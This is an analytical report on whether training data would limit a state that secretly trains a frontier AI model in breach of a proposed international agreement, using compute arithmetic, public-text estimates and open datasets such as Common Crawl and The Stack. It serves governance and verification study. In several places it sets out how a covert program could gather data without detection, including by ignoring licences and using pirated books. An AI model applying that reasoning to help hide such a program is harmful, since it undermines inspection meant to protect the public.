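# Training data for a secret frontier AI model: whether data limits a state that cheats on an AI agreement

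## What a secret program would need, and what it means for data to limit it

Training data is the material an AI model learns from, including web pages, books, code, worked solutions, practice problems and human judgements about which answer is better. It is one of the main inputs to AI development, along with computer chips and algorithms. Proposals for an international limit on AI development focus mostly on chips, which inspectors can find and count. A state that signed such an agreement and then secretly trained a powerful model would also need data. It might run short of data, pay heavily for it, or reveal the program while acquiring it. The likelihood of these problems depends a good deal on the kind of data and on which state is cheating.

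### What an agreement might forbid

No agreement of this kind exists. The United States and China took two steps on AI in 2026, but neither limits the training of models. In September they agreed to a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two months later their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, though neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

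However, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published a full draft agreement in November 2025. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP in total, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state would have to report its plans beforehand, show inspectors all the code and training data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. Many of those models are already public and nobody can recall them, so the draft tries only to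 stop large modifications. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement is missing.

The proposed ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, well below the current frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Anthropic, a leading American developer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it had released that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP, which is up to a hundred times the proposed limit.

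The draft would enforce the limit by restricting hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move within 120 days to a declared facility that is open to inspection. The threshold is based on a calculation that, on fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

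The same calculation looks more worrying for larger hidden clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about 1,000. At that rate, a thousand H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, and ten thousand would reach 10^26 in under four months. Real programs also use chips for experiments and failed runs, so these times are best cases for the cheater. Still, compute would not be much of an obstacle for a state that could hide a cluster of either size.

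A fixed limit on computation also becomes less effective over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. It finds a fall of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025 when later training stages are included. At the slower rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^24 in a little over four years. At the faster rates, the same drop would take between 13 and 20 months. The draft would restrict research partly to slow this decline, and it lets officials lower the thresholds. But *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computation. If a modest hidden cluster is enough, the program's other needs matter more.

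### Chips, algorithms and data

Researchers often describe AI development as a triad. Chips do the arithmetic, algorithms determine which arithmetic to do, and data is what the arithmetic works on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds skilled people, who have to bring the three together.

Modern language models are trained in two stages that use rather different data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict bulk text and code, most of it from the internet. Leading models are trained on trillions of tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word.

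Post-training turns the resulting predictor into something useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this second stage at Anthropic as reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. It teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Bulk text is of little use here, and developers want reasoning traces, which are the steps a model writes on the way to an answer, and checkable tasks, whose answers a program can mark. They build training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tools and automatic marking, where a model can practise longer jobs. They also collect preference labels, which are human judgements of which of two answers is better. Specialist records, such as those from laboratories or factories, can be used in either stage.

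The MIRI draft lets inspectors see the training data of every monitored run and requires those runs to use only approved methods, including for selecting and generating data. These rules work on runs that a state declares, but not on a run in a building that inspectors don't know about.

### Why governance has centred on chips

Sastry and colleagues compare the inputs to AI on four properties that make a thing governable. Chips score "high" on every one.

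| Property | Chips | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability (can outsiders see it?) | High | Low |
| Excludability (can an owner keep others from using it?) | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability (can inspectors measure it?) | High | Medium |
| Supply chain concentration (do few firms make it?) | High | Low |

The reasons are mostly physical. A large AI cluster fills a building and draws tens of megawatts. Whoever holds the chips can cut off everyone else's access, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs to do so.

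Data has almost none of this. Two programs can train on the same file at once and neither loses anything. Once a file is public, anyone can copy it at practically no cost, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem". Copyright, contracts and criminal law restrain copying, but they work poorly across borders and would hardly restrain a government that is already breaking a treaty. A secret program might be freer here than a company, which has to worry about lawsuits. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) adds that data is easy to hide, since it fits on ordinary hard drives.

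Data scores "medium" on excludability rather than "low" because easy copying helps only someone who already has a copy. A company can keep its internal code, or the training environments it has built for its own models, private for as long as its security holds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey of the technology, law and economics of data, makes the same distinction. It says that nobody can be shut out of open government data, that owners can withhold proprietary business data, and that the excludability of AI training collections is "variable". Hausenloy and colleagues think the scarce, high-quality part of the data supply offers an opening for governance, though they expect synthetic data, which AI models write, to weaken that opening.

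*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that although data may be hard to police, training on it at scale takes chips, and chips are visible. This works for declared facilities but not for a hidden cluster, where outsiders can see neither the chips nor the use of the data. They can only notice the program acquiring the data.

### What it would mean for data to bind

People who say data limits a cheating state can mean different things. The strongest claim is that the state cannot reach the capability without certain data, however much time or money it spends. A weaker claim is that the state gets there late or at high cost. Delay can help the other parties a lot, since every extra month gives an informant or an intelligence service another chance to find the program. Cost alone would probably do little to stop a government that has already paid for a secret data centre.

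In the last sense, data limits a program because getting it risks exposure. The data may be plentiful and even cheap, but acquiring it leaves traces, such as purchases from foreign suppliers or the recruitment of many specialists. A program that could get such data quickly might still decide not to, for fear of being caught.

Whichever sense one has in mind, the argument that data binds needs four premises:

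1. A frontier model needs certain kinds of data.
2. The program cannot copy some of that data from public sources.
3. Substitutes, such as synthetic data or the outputs of other models, fall short.
4. Getting the rest is slow, costly or visible.

All four premises have to hold for the same kind of data, which loose versions of the argument overlook. Ordinary web text plainly meets the first premise but mostly fails the second. A hospital's private records meet the second, but a frontier model may do perfectly well without them. The fact that models need huge amounts of data and some data is locked away proves nothing unless the locked-away data is what the models need. The fourth premise also determines which sense of binding follows. The boldest sense requires the rest of the data to be out of reach altogether, not just "slow, costly or visible" to obtain.

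Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a durable halt would have to address chips, algorithms and data together, because progress in one can cancel restrictions on another. For example, a developer with a fixed number of chips can still improve its models by finding better data. Scher also suggests some specific controls on data.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thought data was unlikely to be the main obstacle to further progress or a bottleneck that regulators could use, mainly because synthetic data was starting to work. When the paper appeared in February 2025, several leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Caputo made an exception for specialised data, which might turn out to be essential for particular dangerous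 capabilities.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Scher treats data as a way around a limit on chips. This gives the parties a reason to guard data, but it does not show that a cheater would lack it. Caputo is writing about companies that operate openly, and for them the forecast has held up well so far. The curves Kaplan published show pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falling over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

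It is less clear that this optimism applies to a secret program. Caputo observes that synthetic data turns a data problem into a computing problem, because a developer can use chips to generate the data it lacks. A company with a hundred thousand chips can easily spare some for this, but a hidden program with a few thousand would have to divide them between generating data and training. The third premise could therefore hold, at least in part, for a secret program even if it fails for companies.

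### Two states and two aims

Cheating states could be in very different situations, and two test cases show the range. The established state, most obviously the United States or China, already has large, openly operating AI companies when the agreement starts. Its companies have years of collected text, labels and training environments on their servers, and staff who remember which data mattered. Since data is easy to copy, its government could set aside a duplicate before inspections begin. Its weakness is that inspectors would know where to look. Scher lists established AI developers among the main potential violators, and proposes that they declare themselves and accept monitoring.

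The latecomer state starts with little AI industry. It has to gather its data from scratch, with few experienced people and no ordinary AI business to explain its purchases. But it's possible that nobody is watching it. Scher treats a covert national project unknown to inspectors as a separate threat, where the hard part is discovering that the project exists.

The program's aim matters as much as its starting point. One aim is to match the best models that exist when the agreement takes effect, which is a fixed target. Some of that work is already done. Scher estimated in June 2026 that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run privately, were perhaps several months behind the frontier. A state that downloads one gets the benefit of its pretraining without having the text it was trained on. The state still needs whatever separates that model from the best closed ones.

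The other aim is to surpass every existing model. The program would then have nothing to download and no better model to learn from, so it would have to find or make data that teaches skills no current system has. Companies at the frontier do this all the time, but they have large staffs and a steady flow of users, and a secret program would have no such users. However, its rivals would have agreed to stop advancing, so even slow progress could put it ahead.

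## How much text a hidden training run needs

Ordinary text is the easiest kind of training data to put a number on, because the size of a training run roughly fixes how much text it can use. Developers estimate the computation in a run with a simple formula:

C = 6ND

C is the total computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens the model reads during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

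A developer can use the same amount of computation to train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. In 2022, researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind estimated that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model DeepMind built to test it.

Putting N = D/20 into the formula gives C = 6D²/20, and so

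D = √(20C/6)

At 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban training outright, this comes to 1.8 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have 91 billion parameters. The storage figures below use about four bytes of plain text per token, the figure given in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Storage |
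|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 7 terabytes |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 23 terabytes |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 73 terabytes |

A large hard drive holds about 30 terabytes, so the biggest of these collections would fit in a backpack. The amount of text needed grows with the square root of computation, so a program with a hundredth of a rival's computation needs a tenth as much text.

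### Why real models read more than the rule says

Recent open-weight models are trained on several times more text than the table suggests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on any one token, because it sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, a design called a mixture of experts. Only the parameters in use count toward the computation, so N in the formula is 49 billion, and the run comes to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The Chinchilla rule gives 5.7 trillion tokens for that much computation, and DeepSeek used almost six times as many.

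The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller American model that exceeded the rule by even more. It has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, eight times the text the rule calls for. These figures imply about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, just over the draft's limit.

Running costs explain part of the gap. The rule is for choosing the best model for a given training budget, and it leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a company that expects many users trains a small model for longer than the rule would give, which developers call overtraining. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of nearly 100 and the 70-billion-parameter version by a factor of 10.

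The rest of the gap probably comes from the mixture-of-experts design. DeepMind derived its rule for models that use every parameter on every token, and the best ratio may be higher for models that don't. In a LessWrong comment, Vladimir Nesov used guesses of 60 and 120 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters on each token. With those ratios, a 10^24 FLOP run would need 3 to 4.5 trillion tokens and a 10^26 FLOP run would need 32 to 45 trillion.

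A secret program would have less reason to overtrain because it has no public to serve. It might still want a model that takes little compute to run, since reinforcement learning requires the model to write out huge numbers of attempts, and the state might want thousands of copies working on a few hidden chips. If the program copied Arcee's ratio of tokens to active parameters, a 10^24 run would need about 15 trillion tokens, so a realistic requirement at the draft's limit is between 2 and 15 trillion. At 10^26, DeepSeek's ratio would call for about 106 trillion tokens, or some 420 terabytes. That much text would fit on about fifteen hard drives, but finding enough of good quality would be harder than storing it.

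### How much public text exists

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public human text by multiplying the number of pages in Google's index, their stand-in for the searchable web, by the average amount of text on a page. They got about 510 trillion tokens for 2024, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The interval is wide mainly because nobody outside Google knows how many pages the index holds. Their central estimate is 250 billion pages, with a range from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

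Much of this text is useless for training. Drawing on filtering experiments, they judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. They then multiplied the remaining total by as much as five, because a model can benefit from reading the same text more than once. The result is an "effective stock" of around 400 trillion tokens, which counts good pages several times. Applying the 10% to 40% range to the central estimate leaves something like 50 to 200 trillion usable unique tokens.

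A run at the draft's limit needs only a small part of that. Fifteen trillion tokens is under a third of the low figure, and the 1.8 trillion from the Chinchilla rule is less than a twentieth. A 10^26 FLOP run that follows the rule would also fit easily. Text could run short only for a program that used both 10^26 FLOP and DeepSeek's high ratio of text to model size. It would need 106 trillion tokens, about what the whole searchable web might yield after filtering. That program could instead train a larger model on less text, so the shortage would raise its running costs but not keep it from the capability.

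The estimate leaves out text that search engines can't reach. The same study estimates that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion). Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will get much from this text, because using private messages would seriously violate privacy, the quality is probably low, and the text is split among rival companies. A government might worry less about its citizens' privacy and could order domestic companies to hand over their data, but this wouldn't improve the quality.

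A program has to copy existing human text because it can't have people write what it needs. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year. At that pace, even the 1.8 trillion tokens for a 10^24 run would take about 200,000 typists a year, which would be hard to keep secret.

### How the forecast of a text shortage has held up

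The same study is best known for forecasting when developers would run out of text. Training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year. If fast growth continued, Villalobos and colleagues expected a single model to use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, in a run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. With fivefold overtraining, they expected this to happen a year earlier, in a run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

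The earliest of those years is now almost over, and there is no clear sign that text is running out. The largest training sets disclosed by early 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Two years of growth at the old rate would have taken them to between 60 and 85 trillion, well above DeepSeek's 33 trillion.

Leading American companies don't publish their token counts, but the computation they use gives a rough idea. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of the Claude models Kaplan places below 10^26 FLOP set performance records. Many used "considerably less", a phrase quoted by backslashN. Kaplan's figure includes post-training, so pretraining used only part of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Three years later, most new Claude models had used no more than twice that.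 The forecast shortage of text arrives only after a thousandfold rise in computation.

Anthropic may not be typical, since its co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic also says only that most of this year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOPs. Nesov suspects that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more, and considers a figure of 3 × 10^26 for one of them. Even that run would need only about 32 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule.

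Recent progress in pretraining is also evidence against a shortage, though less direct. Some researchers blamed a lack of good text for the disappointments of early 2025. If that were still holding the leading developers back, their models' predictions would probably be improving more and more slowly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports the opposite at OpenAI. The company's measure of prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen roughly seven times faster, at a rate of about 0.156 a year. This evidence is limited because OpenAI measured the error on its own code, and because better algorithms or synthetic data could be hiding a shortage of human text. Still, any shortage has not stopped the improvement, and 2028 now looks early for the text to run out.

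### Why scarcity reaches the largest developers first

The forecast was about companies with far more computing power than a secret program would have. Even with 10,000 hidden H100 chips, a secret program could perform at most about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Under the Chinchilla rule, a year-long run would need 32 trillion tokens, about as much as DeepSeek collected for its 2026 models. The forecast has public text running out at 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which the program would need about 160 years to reach. With fivefold overtraining, it would run out of public text after 19 years.

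A year of training on a thousand hidden chips needs only about 10 trillion tokens. The program therefore has too few chips to run short of text. Developers with the largest declared clusters would run out first, and an agreement would already have stopped them from growing.

Better algorithms should further reduce the need for text. If the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold, the text needed falls about threefold under the Chinchilla rule. This estimate should be treated with some caution, because some apparent algorithmic progress may be better selection of text, which a latecomer can't be sure of copying.

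Many recent models also outperform their predecessors for reasons other than more text. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan's data show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predict text almost equally well, yet score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its reasoning model o3, but scores 137 against o3's 149. The companies ran these evaluations under different conditions, so small gaps mean little. The pattern fits Kaplan's claim that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's abilities without any improvement in pretraining. A secret program with a fixed library of text could improve its model in the same way if it had tasks for the model to practise on.

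### What happens when a model reads the same text again

A program that can't collect enough unique tokens can train on the ones it has several times, or have a model paraphrase them. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments on repetition in 2023. According to Villalobos and colleagues' summary, repetition could make up for losing up to 75% of the text, which would mean training on the remaining quarter four times. Further passes helped less and less. Under the formula that Muennighoff's team fitted, the maximum gain from repetition was between 3 and 15 times the original collection.

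If the model trained on the same text four times, a 10^24 FLOP run would need about 460 billion tokens of unique text, which is less than two terabytes. A 10^26 FLOP run would need about 4.6 trillion, which fits on one large drive.

Later experiments show that repetition can also make a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, the models eventually began to overfit, meaning that they memorised the text and got worse at predicting new text. Making the model bigger didn't solve this, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. The 2023 formula can't account for this result because it assumes that another pass never hurts. Muennighoff's team knew of the discrepancy and excluded most of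 the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

Kim and colleagues got much better results by changing the training method. They strengthened weight decay, a constant pull on the parameters towards zero that discourages memorising, to about 30 times the usual level. With that change, larger models again outperformed smaller ones, and the best settings used 8 to 16 passes over the text. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together, these methods were projected to be worth up to 5.17 times as much data, a ceiling that assumes unlimited numbers of models of unlimited size. Some of the gain doesn't require running many models. A single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the benefit of averaging them.

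A smaller gain comes from hiding random words in the text, so that the model can't rely on having memorised a passage. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adding this to strong weight decay has the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, based on models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million to 400 million unique tokens. The paper also finds that a shortage of unique text harms large models more than small ones, whereas the standard Chinchilla formula applies the same penalty to both. This is another reason to expect the biggest developers to be affected by a shortage first.

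These later experiments are all tiny. The largest collection Xu and colleagues used is more than 4,000 times smaller than the 1.8 trillion tokens needed for a 10^24 FLOP run. Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained for eight passes, took around 10^19 FLOP, some 75,000 times less than the draft's limit. They project that their gains will persist with more text, but the exact figure of 5.17 is too uncertain to plan a national program around. The evidence for up to about four passes is stronger.

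The newer methods also suit a developer with many chips and little text, while a secret program is more likely to have few chips and plenty of text. Such a program would have no reason to train eight models to save on web pages, which are free, when its chips must be kept hidden. The methods make more sense for small collections of rare text, where even many passes take little compute. In one test, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Using repetition and averaging, they got better results from 4 billion tokens than the ordinary method got from 73 billion. A secret program with only a small amount of valuable specialist text could use it in much the same way.

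## Public text and code that anyone can copy

Other people have already collected most of the text a secret program would need for pretraining, and they give it away. The largest source is the archive of Common Crawl, an American non-profit that has been saving public web pages since 2007 and releases a new crawl roughly once a month. The archive now holds more than 300 billion pages, though many are repeat copies from the same address. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* reports 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, and only 768 million of the addresses were new.

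The full files for that crawl take up 88 tebibytes compressed. A text-only version takes up 6, which would fit on one large hard drive. Anyone can download either from Amazon's cloud storage, and since April 2026 Common Crawl has also copied some crawls to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The terms allow any use, including commercial use (*CORTEX*, 2026). The full files for all the crawls run to petabytes, but a program could start from text that others have already extracted. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, published the text of every crawl from before 2023, which takes up 370 terabytes compressed, or about thirteen large drives. A latecomer state could download all of that text within weeks, leaving aside whether anyone would notice.

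The archive has gaps. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) notes that later filtering cannot recover a page the crawler never fetched. The archive also cuts off long files, at one mebibyte until March 2025 and at five since then. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, so a state that already has such companies could probably draw on pages that a latecomer would lack.

### From raw pages to training text

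Developers turn a raw crawl into training text in four steps, and research groups have published working code for all of them.

They first extract the main text of each page and discard the menus, advertisements and formatting. The text in Common Crawl's ready-made text files is badly extracted. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained one model on those files and an otherwise identical model on text they had extracted themselves, and the model trained on their own text was clearly better. The program would therefore want the full files for recent crawls rather than the text version.

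Next, a small classifier guesses the language of each page. Most developers of open collections keep only English, which removes much of the text. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on faster filtering, sampled 280 billion tokens from the December 2025 crawl, and 54 billion of them were English.

The third step removes duplicates, which are common on the web. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small Chinese model, reports that one drop-down menu of month names appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl. The usual method, MinHash, makes short fingerprints from each page's five-word sequences and treats pages with matching fingerprints as copies.

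Removing more duplicates doesn't always improve a model. When Penedo's team removed duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, 36 trillion tokens shrank to 4 trillion, but a model trained on the result was hardly better than one trained with the duplicates left in. In a crawl from 2013, the tenth of the text that remained was worse than the nine tenths they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online for years and turn up in many crawls, so this method removes them first. The team got better results by removing duplicates within each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens.

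Finally, developers filter for quality. Simple rules remove obvious junk, such as pages where few lines end in punctuation. Li and colleagues then scored pages with a classifier trained on about 400,000 examples. Its good examples were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. They kept the top 10% of pages and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The model scored 64% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 66% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computation to train.

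Savings of that size matter a lot to a program with few AI chips, and the filtering needs little time on them. *FLUX* timed three sets of filtering software, and the slowest needed about 300 processor-hours per terabyte. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary processor cores could filter a hundred crawls as large as November's in about twelve days. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb for educational value took 6,000 hours of H100 time, or six hours on a thousand H100s.

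### How much survives

The table shows what the main open English collections contain after filtering. "Unique" tokens are those left after removing near-duplicates across all crawls. Most of the unique counts come from *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), which describes a collection built at the chipmaker Nvidia.

| Collection | Crawls used | Total tokens | Unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
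| FineWeb | 96 | 15 trillion | At most 4 trillion |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages only) | 96 | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion |
| DCLM-Baseline | All before 2023 | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| Nemotron-CC | 99 | 6.3 trillion, including 1.9 trillion synthetic | 4.4 trillion |

Li's team started from 240 trillion tokens in all languages, so DCLM-Baseline keeps 1.6% of the raw text. These collections have since grown, and Hugging Face's *FineWeb* page now lists more than 18.5 trillion tokens. Nvidia added over 2.5 trillion tokens to its own collection for a model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), but it produced 2.1 trillion of those by having a model rephrase pages Nvidia already had.

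Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion unique tokens, far fewer than the 50 to 200 trillion that the searchable web might yield. It covers only English pages that Common Crawl fetched. It still has more than twice the tokens that the Chinchilla rule gives for a run at the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Four passes over it would supply 17.6 trillion tokens, enough for the overtrained version of that run and almost enough for a 10^26 FLOP run that follows the rule.

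A program that needed more text could also loosen its filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough passes through the data, models with at least 330 million parameters learned more from unfiltered text than from any of five filtered versions. The experiments used at most 10 billion tokens, so it's unclear whether this holds for a large run. Training this way would also take a lot of computing power, which would be a problem for a program short of chips.

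In 2024, public text was good enough to match a leading company's private collection. Su's team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, while Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on the same number of tokens from its own collection, scored 65.3. Their averages across ten tests were nearly equal (64.7 and 64.2). The comparison doesn't show how much better the private collections of 2026 are, and Penedo's team notes that companies guard their filtering recipes closely.

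Germany is the nearest real example of a state that assembled a large collection of training data without a frontier company to copy it from. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model that the German economics ministry paid for. A consortium of institutes and small firms trained it on about 27 trillion tokens in seven weeks of spring 2026, using up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips and a model design that Nvidia had published. On the team's tests, it matches open models that use four to eight times as many parameters per token.

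That run took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula C = 6ND, half the level at which the draft would ban training. The 27 trillion tokens include repeated text, synthetic text and some sources under commercial licence. Germany also has much more expertise than many latecomers would. Even so, the consortium gathered more text than any run at the draft's limit is likely to need.

### Public code

Code is almost as easy to get. The standard collection is The Stack v2, from the open research project BigCode. It draws mainly on Software Heritage, a French non-profit archive of public source code and its revision history. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), cleaning reduced the raw collection from 67.5 terabytes to a training set of about 3 terabytes, or just over 900 billion tokens. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025), a paper on the collection's licensing problems and security flaws, reports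 that it contains more than 3 billion files in over 600 programming and markup languages.

That is probably enough for a run at the draft's limit. The developers of the small Chinese model mentioned above made code 6% of their training text, and 6% of 15 trillion tokens is 900 billion. A program could look for more code in the web crawls. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) ran a code classifier over Common Crawl and collected 562 billion tokens of pages that contain code.

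BigCode limited the first version to code under permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache, which let anyone reuse it with few conditions. *The Stack* (2022) explains that the project later removed code under "weak copyleft" licences, which require people who share a modified file to share its source. These licences covered less than 0.5% of the Python code. Programmers can have their work removed from the second version. A state that ignored licences and removal requests would have more code than BigCode does.

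Besides finished code, programmers leave bug reports, proposed changes, reviewers' objections and later corrections. These records show how the code was written, which a finished file doesn't, and they are closer to the work that developers now want AI agents to do. Some of them are also public. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming, notes that The Stack v2 includes bug reports and proposed changes from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Developers can turn such records into checkable tasks.

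Public archives don't include private repositories, which contain most companies' commercial software, along with internal reviews and design discussions. An established state could get this material from its own technology companies, while a latecomer would have only what its smaller software industry had written. Outsiders can't easily tell how much a model would learn from private code that it couldn't learn from public code. Large commercial systems tend to differ from the small projects that fill GitHub, so I expect training on private code to give coding agents some advantage, but probably a modest one.

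### Books and papers

Books are long and carefully edited. Most recent ones are under copyright, but several leading developers got them from unauthorised online libraries. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Court records in *Kadrey v. Meta* show that Meta also took books from such libraries. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its DeepSeek-VL model lists e-books from Anna's Archive, one of the largest of these libraries, among its sources.

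Seven million books, at roughly 100,000 tokens each, would contain about 700 billion tokens before removing any duplicates. That would be more than a third of the Chinchilla requirement at 10^24 FLOP.

The judge ruled that training on books could be lawful but that building a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. A secret program is unlikely to have to pay such a settlement, because authors can't sue over training they don't know about.

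A developer could also do without pirated books. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) provides about two trillion tokens of multilingual text that is out of copyright or permissively licensed, slightly more than the 1.8 trillion the rule gives. Many scientific papers are also free. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a fully documented small model, was trained partly on a public collection of mathematical text and research papers.

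Books and papers may matter less than their reputation suggests. Li's team replaced a third of a model's web text with Wikipedia, books, papers, code and answers from question-and-answer sites. This helped when the web text was poorly filtered, but it slightly hurt a model trained on their best web text. The model had only about a billion parameters and the tests mostly covered general knowledge, so a large model might still benefit more from books.

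### Whether the open web is closing

All of this depends on public text staying public, which website owners are trying to change. Common Crawl keeps a register of sites that have asked it not to crawl them, including the BBC, *The Guardian* and Reuters. One trade association's entry alone covers more than 900 news sites. In *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, Tobitt (2026) reports that a second association has demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected articles and delete the ones it has.

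Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, argue that blocking, lawsuits and exclusive licensing deals have already made the web measurably less open. They add that owners are more likely to withhold the more valuable material. This is a problem for anyone who wants to collect good text from now on.

Results from the crawls are mixed. *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025) reported 2.42 billion pages from 47.6 million hosts. The November 2026 crawl had 9% fewer pages and 13% fewer hosts, but it found slightly more new addresses (768 million against 763 million). Two crawls are too few to show a trend, and Common Crawl's own settings affect how much it collects. Some site owners also want AI systems to read their pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 files that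 sites provide for AI readers. However, a plugin had generated two thirds of them, so many owners may have given little thought to providing them.

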